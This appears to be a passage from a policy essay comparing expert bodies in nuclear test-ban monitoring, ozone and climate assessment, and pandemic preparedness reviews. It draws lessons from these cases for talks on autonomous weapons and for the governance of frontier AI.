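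Negotiators kept arguing about underground tests. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. They never closed that gap, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a full ban anyway. But fallout had risen sharply, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a treaty that left out underground tests, and the negotiators finished it in ten days.

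The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It did not mention verification, because each country would rely on its own instruments. The United States had insisted on international controls since 1946, and it probably would not have signed such a text if the experts had not established that tests in the air and the sea were easy to detect. Their findings do not explain the ban on tests in space. The 1958 conference recommended no system for detecting those tests, and an American panel warned in 1962 that they would be hard to spot, but governments accepted the risk because they wanted the treaty.

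Fallout dropped, but weapons development barely slowed. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that a large underground programme continued, and over the next three decades countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Pugwash and its claims

Scientists from East and West also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They attended as individuals, although many of them advised their governments.

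One well-documented case of influence dates from 1962, when three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record inside a country without foreign staff. That autumn Soviet diplomats offered black boxes in the official negotiations, a proposal that Richards and Zavales trace to the scientists' suggestion. A few weeks later the diplomats named three possible sites. The United States refused to accept the boxes in place of inspections, and talks on the details ended in January 1963 without agreement. The treaty that summer did not include them.

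Participants have claimed much more. Pugwash, which shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, has taken some of the credit for the 1963 treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the limits on missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972. It may well deserve some, since private conversations can change minds without leaving a written record. But the claims depend heavily on the memories of people who were there, many of whom could also reach their governments in other ways. The evidence is weaker than for the black boxes, where a specific proposal from a known meeting soon reappeared in a government's official position. Chinese and Western scientists now meet unofficially in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, while the United States and China have agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI.

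### A group that worked without a treaty

After 1963 the disarmament conference in Geneva occasionally invited seismologists to discuss underground tests. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left one such meeting in July 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that they thought experts needed to work together continuously under a clear political mandate. Console also attended that meeting and later served in the group that came out of it.

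The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to specify an international system for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events. The Group had to choose a worldwide network from existing and planned stations, arrange for them to exchange data, and design centres to process the results. It could leave governments to decide whether the system was good enough for a treaty. Scientists from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined later.

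The three nuclear powers briefly resumed talks on a full test ban in the late 1970s, but no other negotiations took place until January 1994. In the meantime, the Group worked with earthquakes, which happen every day, are not secret and produce the same kinds of wave as bombs. At first, staff at each station measured signals by eye and telexed a few numbers for each, such as the arrival time and strength, over weather services' links. Full recordings were available only on request. After some small trials, the Group ran three worldwide tests of the data exchange.

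| Test | What countries exchanged | Who processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly short measurements of each signal | Experimental international data centres |
| 1991 | Measurements and full recordings, over fast links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Data in real time, at first seismic only, later also sound and radioactivity | One prototype centre in Arlington |

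More than 50 countries took part in the third test, which began during negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and continued after they ended. The treaty's monitoring system adopted much of what the Group had tried out. The test's plan had 58 main stations and 93 auxiliary ones, while the treaty has 50 main stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary ones that supply it on request. The treaty's data centre in Vienna received the prototype centre's software in instalments, the last in early 2002. Many of the Group's members went to work for the treaty organisation or joined its technical committee.

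Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic monitoring institute, say that the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's results. Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary for all of its 20 years, so he is not neutral, but the stations and software can be traced without relying on his opinion. They do not show that the Group brought about the treaty. The end of the Cold War did far more to make it possible, and Ringdal and his colleagues themselves write of a window of political opportunity. Because of the Group's work, the negotiators had a working seismic system when that opportunity came, and did not have to argue about a theoretical one.

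### The treaty is still not in force

The Geneva conference decides by consensus, and in August 1996 India blocked the finished text. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. But the negotiators had required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force, so any one of them could still block it.

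The treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. That left the treaty without nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, Russia, China and India.

A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the monitoring system in the meantime. By late 2021 it had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, and the network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. However, the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site, because inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. It also does not judge whether a country has broken the ban. The treaty leaves that to the member states, so governments still have to decide what a doubtful signal means, the question that divided the experts in 1959.

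The Group got from a finding to a tested ability but skipped a step in between. The office has staff, money and a record of success, but no law gives it full powers.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once a person has switched them on, select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Experts started discussing them at the UN in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. After three years of informal meetings, the convention's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any member state can take part, and the delegates speak for their governments.

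The group decides by consensus, so a single objection can remove a proposal. In August 2018 delegates from 88 states negotiated until 1.15 on the morning after the last scheduled day, but recommended only that they keep exploring options, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. In 2023 the members gave the group the more definite task of drawing up elements of a possible "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be binding. The terms, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), again required consensus and allowed ten days of meetings a year. The campaign complained that this was still far from negotiating.

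The group agreed on a set of elements, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. By August, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report, and early on 21 November they gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference used the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament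 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. The argument for the rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, and a ban that they ignore may do little on a battlefield. In 1997 a large group of states left the same convention's slow talks on landmines and agreed a complete ban elsewhere, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The ban probably still reduced the use of mines, because many of the states that did join had been using them. Leaving out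 the major powers is more of a problem for autonomous weapons, because the countries that oppose binding rules include leading developers.

### Telling preparation from delay

Long talks and repeated extensions are poor evidence of stalling, so they do not show that the autonomous weapons talks are less serious than the seismologists' were. Governments renewed the seismologists' mandate more than once too, and the nuclear powers kept testing while the seismologists met. A government that did not want a test ban could point to its experts in Geneva as proof of good faith.

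The subject of the talks matters more. The Group of Scientific Experts could answer many of its questions by experiment. It could test whether a message from a station in India reached Stockholm, and whether two data centres placed an earthquake in the same spot. Experts on autonomous weapons can't use a trial to find out how much human control is enough, because that is a political choice. A consensus among officials can only postpone that choice until their governments make it. The 1950s test ban talks had the same problem. Richards and Zavales argue that scientists got into difficulty whenever they moved from how much a network could detect to whether that was acceptable.

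The seismologists' countries also got better earthquake data and learned what their neighbours' instruments could do, whether or not a treaty followed. A state that walked out would have lost both benefits. By contrast, a state building autonomous weapons loses nothing while talks about them continue, and can keep building.

Still, negotiators could quickly use the elements agreed in 2026 if the opposing governments changed their minds. The new deadline provides a fairly clear test. If the group recommends a binding protocol in 2028 and the members open it for signature, its 14 years of talks will have served as preparation. If it asks for another extension with the legal form still undecided, the critics will have the better case.

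Experts on autonomous weapons could also study how a country could show that a person had approved a strike, which is closer to the question the seismologists worked on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Engineers from rival states could test tamper-proof records, for example, before anyone had agreed which weapons to prohibit. For frontier AI, they could run a trial exchange of incident reports, or test the same model separately and compare the results. The seismologists had a big advantage over such a group, because earthquakes gave them a steady supply of public, harmless practice signals. The most useful data about frontier models belong to companies and armed forces that have good reasons to keep them secret.

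## Why did expert assessment bring faster action on ozone than on climate?

The seismologists had a monitoring system ready long before governments wanted a treaty, but experts on the ozone layer had a shorter wait. Governments agreed on binding cuts in 1987, 13 years after two chemists first described the danger. Climate was no slower by that measure. The Kyoto Protocol came in 1997, 12 years after scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, put global warming on governments' agenda. But greenhouse gas emissions kept rising afterwards, whereas world production of ozone-destroying chemicals fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

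### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift upwards intact until sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions that releases the atom to react again.

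The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half and that the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone was purely speculative. Most European governments agreed with him and left the matter to voluntary codes.

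In March 1977, representatives of 32 countries met in Washington and adopted a 21-point research plan, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to carry it out. UNEP reports that officials from 11 countries attended the committee's third session, in Paris in 1979, as did the American chemical manufacturers' association. The committee kept reviewing research but had no controls to enforce.

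Negotiations on a treaty followed in the early 1980s. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the agreements, dates the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. That year the United States began asking other countries to copy its spray-can ban, which would have cost the United States almost nothing because it already had the ban. The Europeans refused, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to share research and data but did not limit any chemicals.

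Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957, which nobody had predicted. In 1986 UNEP held a two-part workshop on controlling CFCs, in Rome in May and in Leesburg, Virginia, in September (UNEP, *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop*, 1986). Participants could discuss production figures, costs and possible rules there before anyone had to defend a negotiating position.

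Formal talks began in December 1986 and ended in Montreal in September 1987. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent, while the Europeans had proposed a freeze. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, a related group of chemicals in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries got ten extra years, and members had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

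Governments soon tightened the target of a 50 per cent cut. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. UNEP's *Action on Ozone* counts five revisions in about a decade.

### The technology panel

The protocol required its members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. UNEP organised four panels late in 1988, on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. According to UNEP, the technology and economics panels merged in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

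Parson (2002), in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, explains why this panel was unusual. Its organisers decided that companies held most of the knowledge they needed. They set up a working group for each kind of use, such as refrigeration, solvents, foams and aerosols, and filled the groups mainly with engineers from firms that bought the chemicals. Until 1990 they excluded CFC manufacturers because negotiators distrusted them.

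Each group took one use at a time and asked what could replace the chemical, how much of that use could be eliminated, and by when. Electronics firms, for example, had been cleaning circuit boards with a CFC. Engineers could compare water-based cleaners with soldering methods that made cleaning unnecessary. The groups left the decision to governments, but they often reported that cuts could go further and faster than anyone had believed. Parson found that these judgements usually proved right or slightly too cautious.

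Companies do not normally send their best engineers to help write restrictions on their own business, but these companies did because the 1987 protocol had already imposed the restrictions. A firm that depended on CFCs had to find alternatives quickly, and in the working groups its staff could work on the problem with experts from rival firms while protected from competition law. Firms also learned early which markets were about to open. Where they thought they could still block further controls, they sent less capable people, and the reports were worse.

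The organisers expected participants to favour their own products, so they chose people with similar expertise but opposing interests, who could challenge each other's exaggerations. For example, makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, while the firms that would have to pay for it wanted a slower one. Members now also declare their interests publicly, and UNEP's *TEAP members* collects the declarations.

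Governments kept giving the panel more work. According to UNEP, it judges requests to keep using a banned chemical where no replacement is ready, and in May 2026 it reported on how much money the fund that helps developing countries comply will need for 2027 to 2029.

### Climate and the IPCC

Scientists had understood for decades that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and had reported this in several assessments with little effect. In October 1985, an international group meeting at Villach concluded that warming in the first half of the twenty-first century could be greater than any in human history, and that governments should begin to consider a treaty. In 1986, the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up a small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases.

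The Advisory Group's members answered to the organisations that had appointed them, and governments had no say in what they recommended. The US government in particular wanted a body that governments controlled. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments, and the Advisory Group soon faded.

The IPCC published its first report in 1990. In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set a goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate but imposed no binding limits on emissions, mainly because the United States opposed them. The Kyoto Protocol then required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008 to 2012, but required no cuts from developing countries. Five months before the protocol was adopted,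 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries in this way, and the United States never ratified it.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC produces a report. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's bureau chooses authors from among them for their expertise, while balancing regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors do no new research for the report. They divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit emissions. They state how sure they are in fixed terms. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

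Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing. Government delegates then meet the lead authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which the delegates accept as a whole without editing.

Governments approve every sentence of the IPCC's summary, so they cannot easily dismiss it later. This gives the IPCC a legitimacy that the Advisory Group never had. The process can still produce strong wording. In 2021 every government accepted a summary that called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet.

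But approval is slow, and it gives governments control over the summary, which is the part of the report that most people read. In 2014, delegates in Berlin deleted graphs showing emissions by countries' income from the summary, although the full report kept them. The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1988, while the ozone technology panel reports every year.

Parson's main complaint is that the IPCC used the same procedure to review atmospheric science and to assess ways of cutting emissions. University scientists can review published research on the atmosphere, but they know much less about what a cement works could change by a certain date, and few people from industry took part. He judged the IPCC's reports on cutting emissions too broad to help either ministers or firms.

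### What moved governments on ozone?

Peter Haas, a political scientist, credited the action on ozone to an "epistemic community", a network of experts in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and had influence with governments. Officials who took part in the ozone talks often say something similar, that scientists persuaded governments by presenting a united view.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, thinks this account gets both the history and the dates wrong. The most important assessment of long-term ozone loss, by the Ozone Trends Panel, came out in 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It therefore could not have produced the agreement, though Sunstein includes it among the findings that helped bring it about. The assessment can help explain later action, since DuPont announced within two weeks of the report that it would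 stop making CFCs.

American and European negotiators also drew opposite conclusions from the same research until the last months of the negotiations. Their industries differed more than their scientists did. American firms had already lost the spray-can market and were looking for substitutes. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a leading producer. Britain changed sides when the company came to expect profits from substitutes.

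Karen Litfin, another political scientist, thought the way people framed the knowledge mattered more than how many experts shared it. In the ozone case, scientists had spoken of a gradual thinning, but after 1985 everyone spoke of a "hole". Grundmann agrees that this made the problem feel urgent. It is hard to tell how much of the urgency came from the word and how much from the discovery itself, and European governments that knew about the hole still began the 1987 talks by asking for a freeze.

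Sunstein explains both treaties by what the United States expected to gain and lose. His ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency at the time, and his climate figures come from a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Expected effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
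| The same ozone cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same climate cuts by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the climate figures in 1990 dollars. By these estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. Such calculations seem to have mattered. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strong controls, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls.

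The table exaggerates the contrast between the two problems. The ozone benefits include more than five million American skin cancer deaths avoided by 2165, and the analysts gave those distant lives considerable weight. Sunstein acknowledges that estimates of the benefits of climate action also rise steeply when analysts give the distant future similar weight. The $12 billion is the value of Kyoto alone, a weak treaty that Nordhaus and Boyer expected to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion. Sunstein thinks a better-designed climate treaty would be worth having.

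A country's overall costs and benefits also do not automatically decide its policy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* makes this objection, and the ozone story supports it. In 1982 American delegates said that, given what they now knew, they would not have banned spray cans. The next year the US government was campaigning for a worldwide ban. This change seems to have been due more to a new head of the environment agency than to any new calculation.

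The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Sunstein draws on, pays more attention to what happens when a country stays out or cheats. If some countries restrict a chemical, factories can move to those that do not. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made such moves unattractive, but the Kyoto Protocol had no similar measure.

Money also made it easier to bring poorer countries into the ozone effort. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that substitutes were cheap enough for rich countries to pay developing ones not to build CFC industries. The most likely victims of climate change, however, are relatively poor and cannot pay the big emitters to stop.

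Costs therefore best explain who wanted an agreement in 1987. They explain less well why a 50 per cent cut became a complete phase-out within three years, because the costs were changing. In 1979 RAND had concluded that the United States could give up at most 25 per cent of its CFC use at any price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had said 50 per cent. Both had relied heavily on what industry told them. Ten years later, the technology panel studied the same uses and found that much more could be eliminated. Parson argues that the panel also made the cuts easier, because its members took the solutions back to their firms and urged others to adopt them.

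His explanation complements Sunstein's. Cost estimates have to come from people who know the technology, and those people had little reason to help until a binding rule threatened their business.

### When assessments have influence

The Global Environmental Assessment project, which produced the studies of salience, credibility and legitimacy by Cash and colleagues, compared a wider range of cases over several years. According to *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), the researchers began by looking for influential reports but soon decided that this was a mistake. In almost every case, what mattered was the longer process behind the report, in which scientists, officials and others collected data, argued and learned from one another.

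They also found that the same assessment could influence some people greatly and others hardly at all. Global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in rich countries. Some farmers in Zimbabwe used forecasts based on El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, to decide what to plant, while others ignored them. Officials in Maine and Hawaii had projections of sea-level rise. These had little direct effect on how either state managed its coast, but they contributed to slower changes in how people there thought about it.

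Some assessments gained influence because politics changed, even though the assessments themselves did not. This largely explains why studies of acid rain became more influential in Central and Eastern Europe. One chapter of the book examines both political conditions and the content of the assessment to explain why Villach succeeded where earlier assessments had failed.

Clark and colleagues advise organisers to work with existing networks, plan for several audiences, help people gain the skills to take part, and expect influence to build over years. They present their conclusions as propositions for others to test, because they chose their cases to explore the subject and not as a representative sample.

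### Why famous cases prove little

The ozone case is famous because it ended well. Expert panels were involved in most such successes, but also in many cases that have been forgotten. Clark and colleagues count two or three global assessments completed each year between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s on climate, ozone and acid rain alone. Judging whether assessment causes action requires knowing how often action followed in all of those cases, and how often it came without an assessment.

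Cause can also run the other way, since governments tend to call in experts when they are already close to acting. The ozone technology panel began work only after governments had agreed to halve CFC use. If governments always behaved like this, panels would come before new rules even if the experts contributed nothing.

Comparing ozone with climate does not settle the question, because the two cases differ in too many ways. Grundmann notes that five chemical companies in four countries dominated CFC production, while almost every economic activity emits greenhouse gases. The harm from ozone loss was also easier to picture and cheaper to remedy. Any one of these differences could by itself explain the faster action on ozone. Sunstein warns that he has only two cases to go on.

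Two comparisons within the ozone case are somewhat better evidence. The United States and Europe had the same science but different industries, so the science alone cannot explain their disagreement. Between 1979 and 1989, experts twice assessed many of the same uses of the same chemicals, with very different results. The method of assessment changed over those ten years, but governments also adopted a treaty and industry made progress with substitutes. The second comparison therefore suggests that a panel of engineers helped governments go further, but does not show how much further.

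### What frontier AI shares with ozone

A few companies in a few countries develop frontier AI, just as a few produced CFCs. Governments could convene all of them, and engineers from rival developers know enough to challenge one another's claims about what is feasible. Governments could also give a panel of AI developers protection under competition law similar to that of the ozone working groups. Having few producers helps less once a developer releases a model's weights, because users can then copy the model, which buyers of spray cans could not do with CFCs.

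The ozone panels also had substitutes to work with. A pump spray delivers deodorant as well as a CFC aerosol does, so people could give up CFCs without giving up deodorant. A panel on AI could not offer ministers a harmless replacement, because the abilities that make a frontier model useful for writing software also make it useful for breaking into computers. The panel might still do what Parson proposed for climate and divide the problem into questions small enough for engineers to judge, such as how soon developers could protect their model weights against theft by a well-equipped state.

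AI also has no agreed measure of harm. The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a number for how much ozone a ton of it destroys compared with a ton of a common CFC. One kind of halon scores ten, so a country that gives up a ton of it gets as much credit as for giving up ten tons of the CFC. Negotiators could add up everything a country used and argue about one figure. For AI, they can count the computing power used to train a model, but nobody can convert this into expected damage. Bommasani's proposal that AI researchers borrow the IPCC's procedures might produce a clearer account of what they agree on, but it would not supply a unit for measuring harm.

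The engineers on the ozone panel worked hard because their companies faced a deadline. Most current rules on frontier AI call for developers to report incidents or publish their safety plans, and a company can do both without changing its product much. If governments convened industry experts before setting any limit that companies would struggle to meet, they would probably get the same kind of answer RAND and the National Academy got in 1979, when they heard that deep cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous.

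## Did reviews of pandemic preparedness prepare governments for COVID-19?

In the years before COVID-19, health experts graded governments on how ready they were for an epidemic, whereas the ozone panels had worked out what companies could change. The health experts found many of the real gaps, but governments had closed only some of them by 2020. The United States and Britain received the highest grades in 2019, yet they were among the rich countries with the most deaths per head in 2020.

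### How the Joint External Evaluation works

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require almost every country to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. At first governments reported on their own progress. By 2014, two years after the original deadline, only about 30 per cent had met the requirements, and Ebola was spreading through West Africa. In February 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a tool for a stricter check, the Joint External Evaluation.

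A country has to ask for an evaluation. Officials from its health, agriculture and other ministries first grade the country on 48 indicators in 19 technical areas, such as laboratories, vaccination and disease surveillance. Scores run from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain). A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week to review the evidence. According to WHO, the officials and experts decide the final scores and recommended actions together. The government is supposed to put the most urgent recommendations, called priority actions, into a national plan, which donors may help to fund. WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* reports that 116 countries had completed an evaluation by the end of May 2022.

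Ministers find it hard to reject scores that their own officials helped to set. But joint scoring also lets host governments bargain over their scores, and WHO cannot make them carry out the priority actions.

### The Global Health Security Index

Governments could not opt out of the Global Health Security Index, published on 24 October 2019. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, produced it with researchers from the Economist Intelligence Unit. They answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries from published information, such as laws, plans and international databases, without visiting the countries. They then converted each country's answers into a score out of 100.

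The average score on the 2019 Global Health Security Index was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The 60 richest countries averaged only 51.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*.

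The index gave a low opinion of the world's readiness, so COVID-19 did not refute its main message. The ranking is harder to defend.

### Two other warnings that autumn

In 2018, WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of political leaders and health experts, to report on the world's readiness. Its first report, *A World at Risk*, warned in September 2019 that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The board asked for seven actions, one of which was for heads of government to fund preparedness. It set measures of progress for September 2020, a date that fell nine months into the pandemic.

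On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a tabletop exercise in New York. Fifteen people from business, government and public health spent about three and a half hours discussing an invented coronavirus that spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people within 18 months. The organisers had picked a coronavirus as a plausible threat because the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS had already caused deadly outbreaks. They later had to explain that they had not predicted the real outbreak.

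The organizers of Event 201 published their recommendations on 17 January 2020. Most concerned cooperation between governments and companies on matters such as supplies, travel, vaccines and false information. These topics were sensible, but COVID-19 had already reached Thailand and Japan. No government had convened Event 201, so no ministry was obliged to respond to the recommendations.

### Exercise Cygnus

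Britain had run a much larger exercise three years earlier. More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. They came from the Department of Health, 12 other ministries, the health service, local emergency planning groups, six prisons and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They worked from their usual desks as far as possible, by phone and email, and ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

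Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. It began in week seven of the outbreak, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* judged the command structure sound, but described Britain's plans, policies and capability as "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

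The report made four main recommendations and listed 22 detailed lessons. It asked the government to:

- write a single overview of who would do what in a pandemic, because the existing plans were scattered and some referred to organisations that no longer existed;
- prepare emergency legislation;
- find out how the public would react to measures such as mass burials or rationed hospital care;
- plan for extra capacity in hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead.

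One warning came from local officials, who doubted that social care could cope if hospitals moved patients out to free beds. In the spring of 2020 English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, and until mid-April they did not routinely test them for the virus first. The warning from Cygnus was about whether care homes had the capacity, not about the danger that patients would bring the infection with them.

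In February 2017 a committee of senior ministers ordered a work programme on pandemic influenza, run by a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published a government stocktake from June 2020 that shows the programme's progress.

| Status of the 22 lessons in June 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| Fully addressed | 8 |
| Partly addressed | 6 |
| Work still under way | 8 |

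Officials had not produced the overview of the whole response, which was the report's first recommendation. They had left it until last and then paused it to work on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. That October a health minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament (2020). That could be true even though the government had finished only eight of them.

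Cygnus did help in one clear case. After the exercise, officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The work on legal powers went almost all the way from a finding to a tested ability. Most of the other lessons were accepted and assigned to someone, but nobody had the staff or time to finish acting on them. No further exercise on the scale of Cygnus tested the results before the pandemic.

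Hallett (2024) concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, that the country was "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency" of any kind, although in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed it was one of the best prepared in the world. Public services were already running close to or beyond capacity, and high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable. According to BBC's *What else did Baroness Hallett say?*, she also called the 2011 pandemic strategy outdated and the system of bodies responsible for preparedness labyrinthine.

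### Did high scores go with fewer deaths?

Within months of the first outbreaks, researchers began comparing countries' preparedness scores with their death counts. One early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, used deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation. Both figures should have been negative if preparedness had reduced deaths and nothing else had interfered. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so choosing one over the other would not have helped.

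The raw comparison has serious faults, however. A country with good laboratories and death registers finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparedness can make its figures look worse. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. The virus also reached many of those countries early. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) measured severity with an epidemic model and also looked at excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number. It concluded that the apparent harm from being prepared came largely from these faults.

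Even within Europe, the relationship between index scores and deaths depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the major EU countries and Britain and found that countries with higher scores had more deaths per head early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Vaccines arrived during that period, and eastern European countries, which had relatively few deaths at first, suffered severe later waves. The reversal may therefore reflect wealth and willingness to be vaccinated as much as preparedness.

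*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, shows how the result changes when researchers correct for one fault at a time. It holds national income constant and gives the ratio by which death rates change with every 10 per cent on the index. A ratio below 1 means that better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

| Death rate 300 days after the first reported case | Ratio | Margin of uncertainty |
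|---|---|---|
| As countries reported it | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for deaths that countries missed | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missed deaths and for age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, each 10 per cent increase in the index score was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, although the margin of error just includes no effect. The link was stronger after 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84, which fits the idea that preparation matters most before other countries have had time to catch up. The evaluation's scores for detecting outbreaks had the strongest link, with a ratio of 0.73.

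The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators also adjusted for factors such as age when they compared 177 countries in the *Lancet* in 2022, but they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

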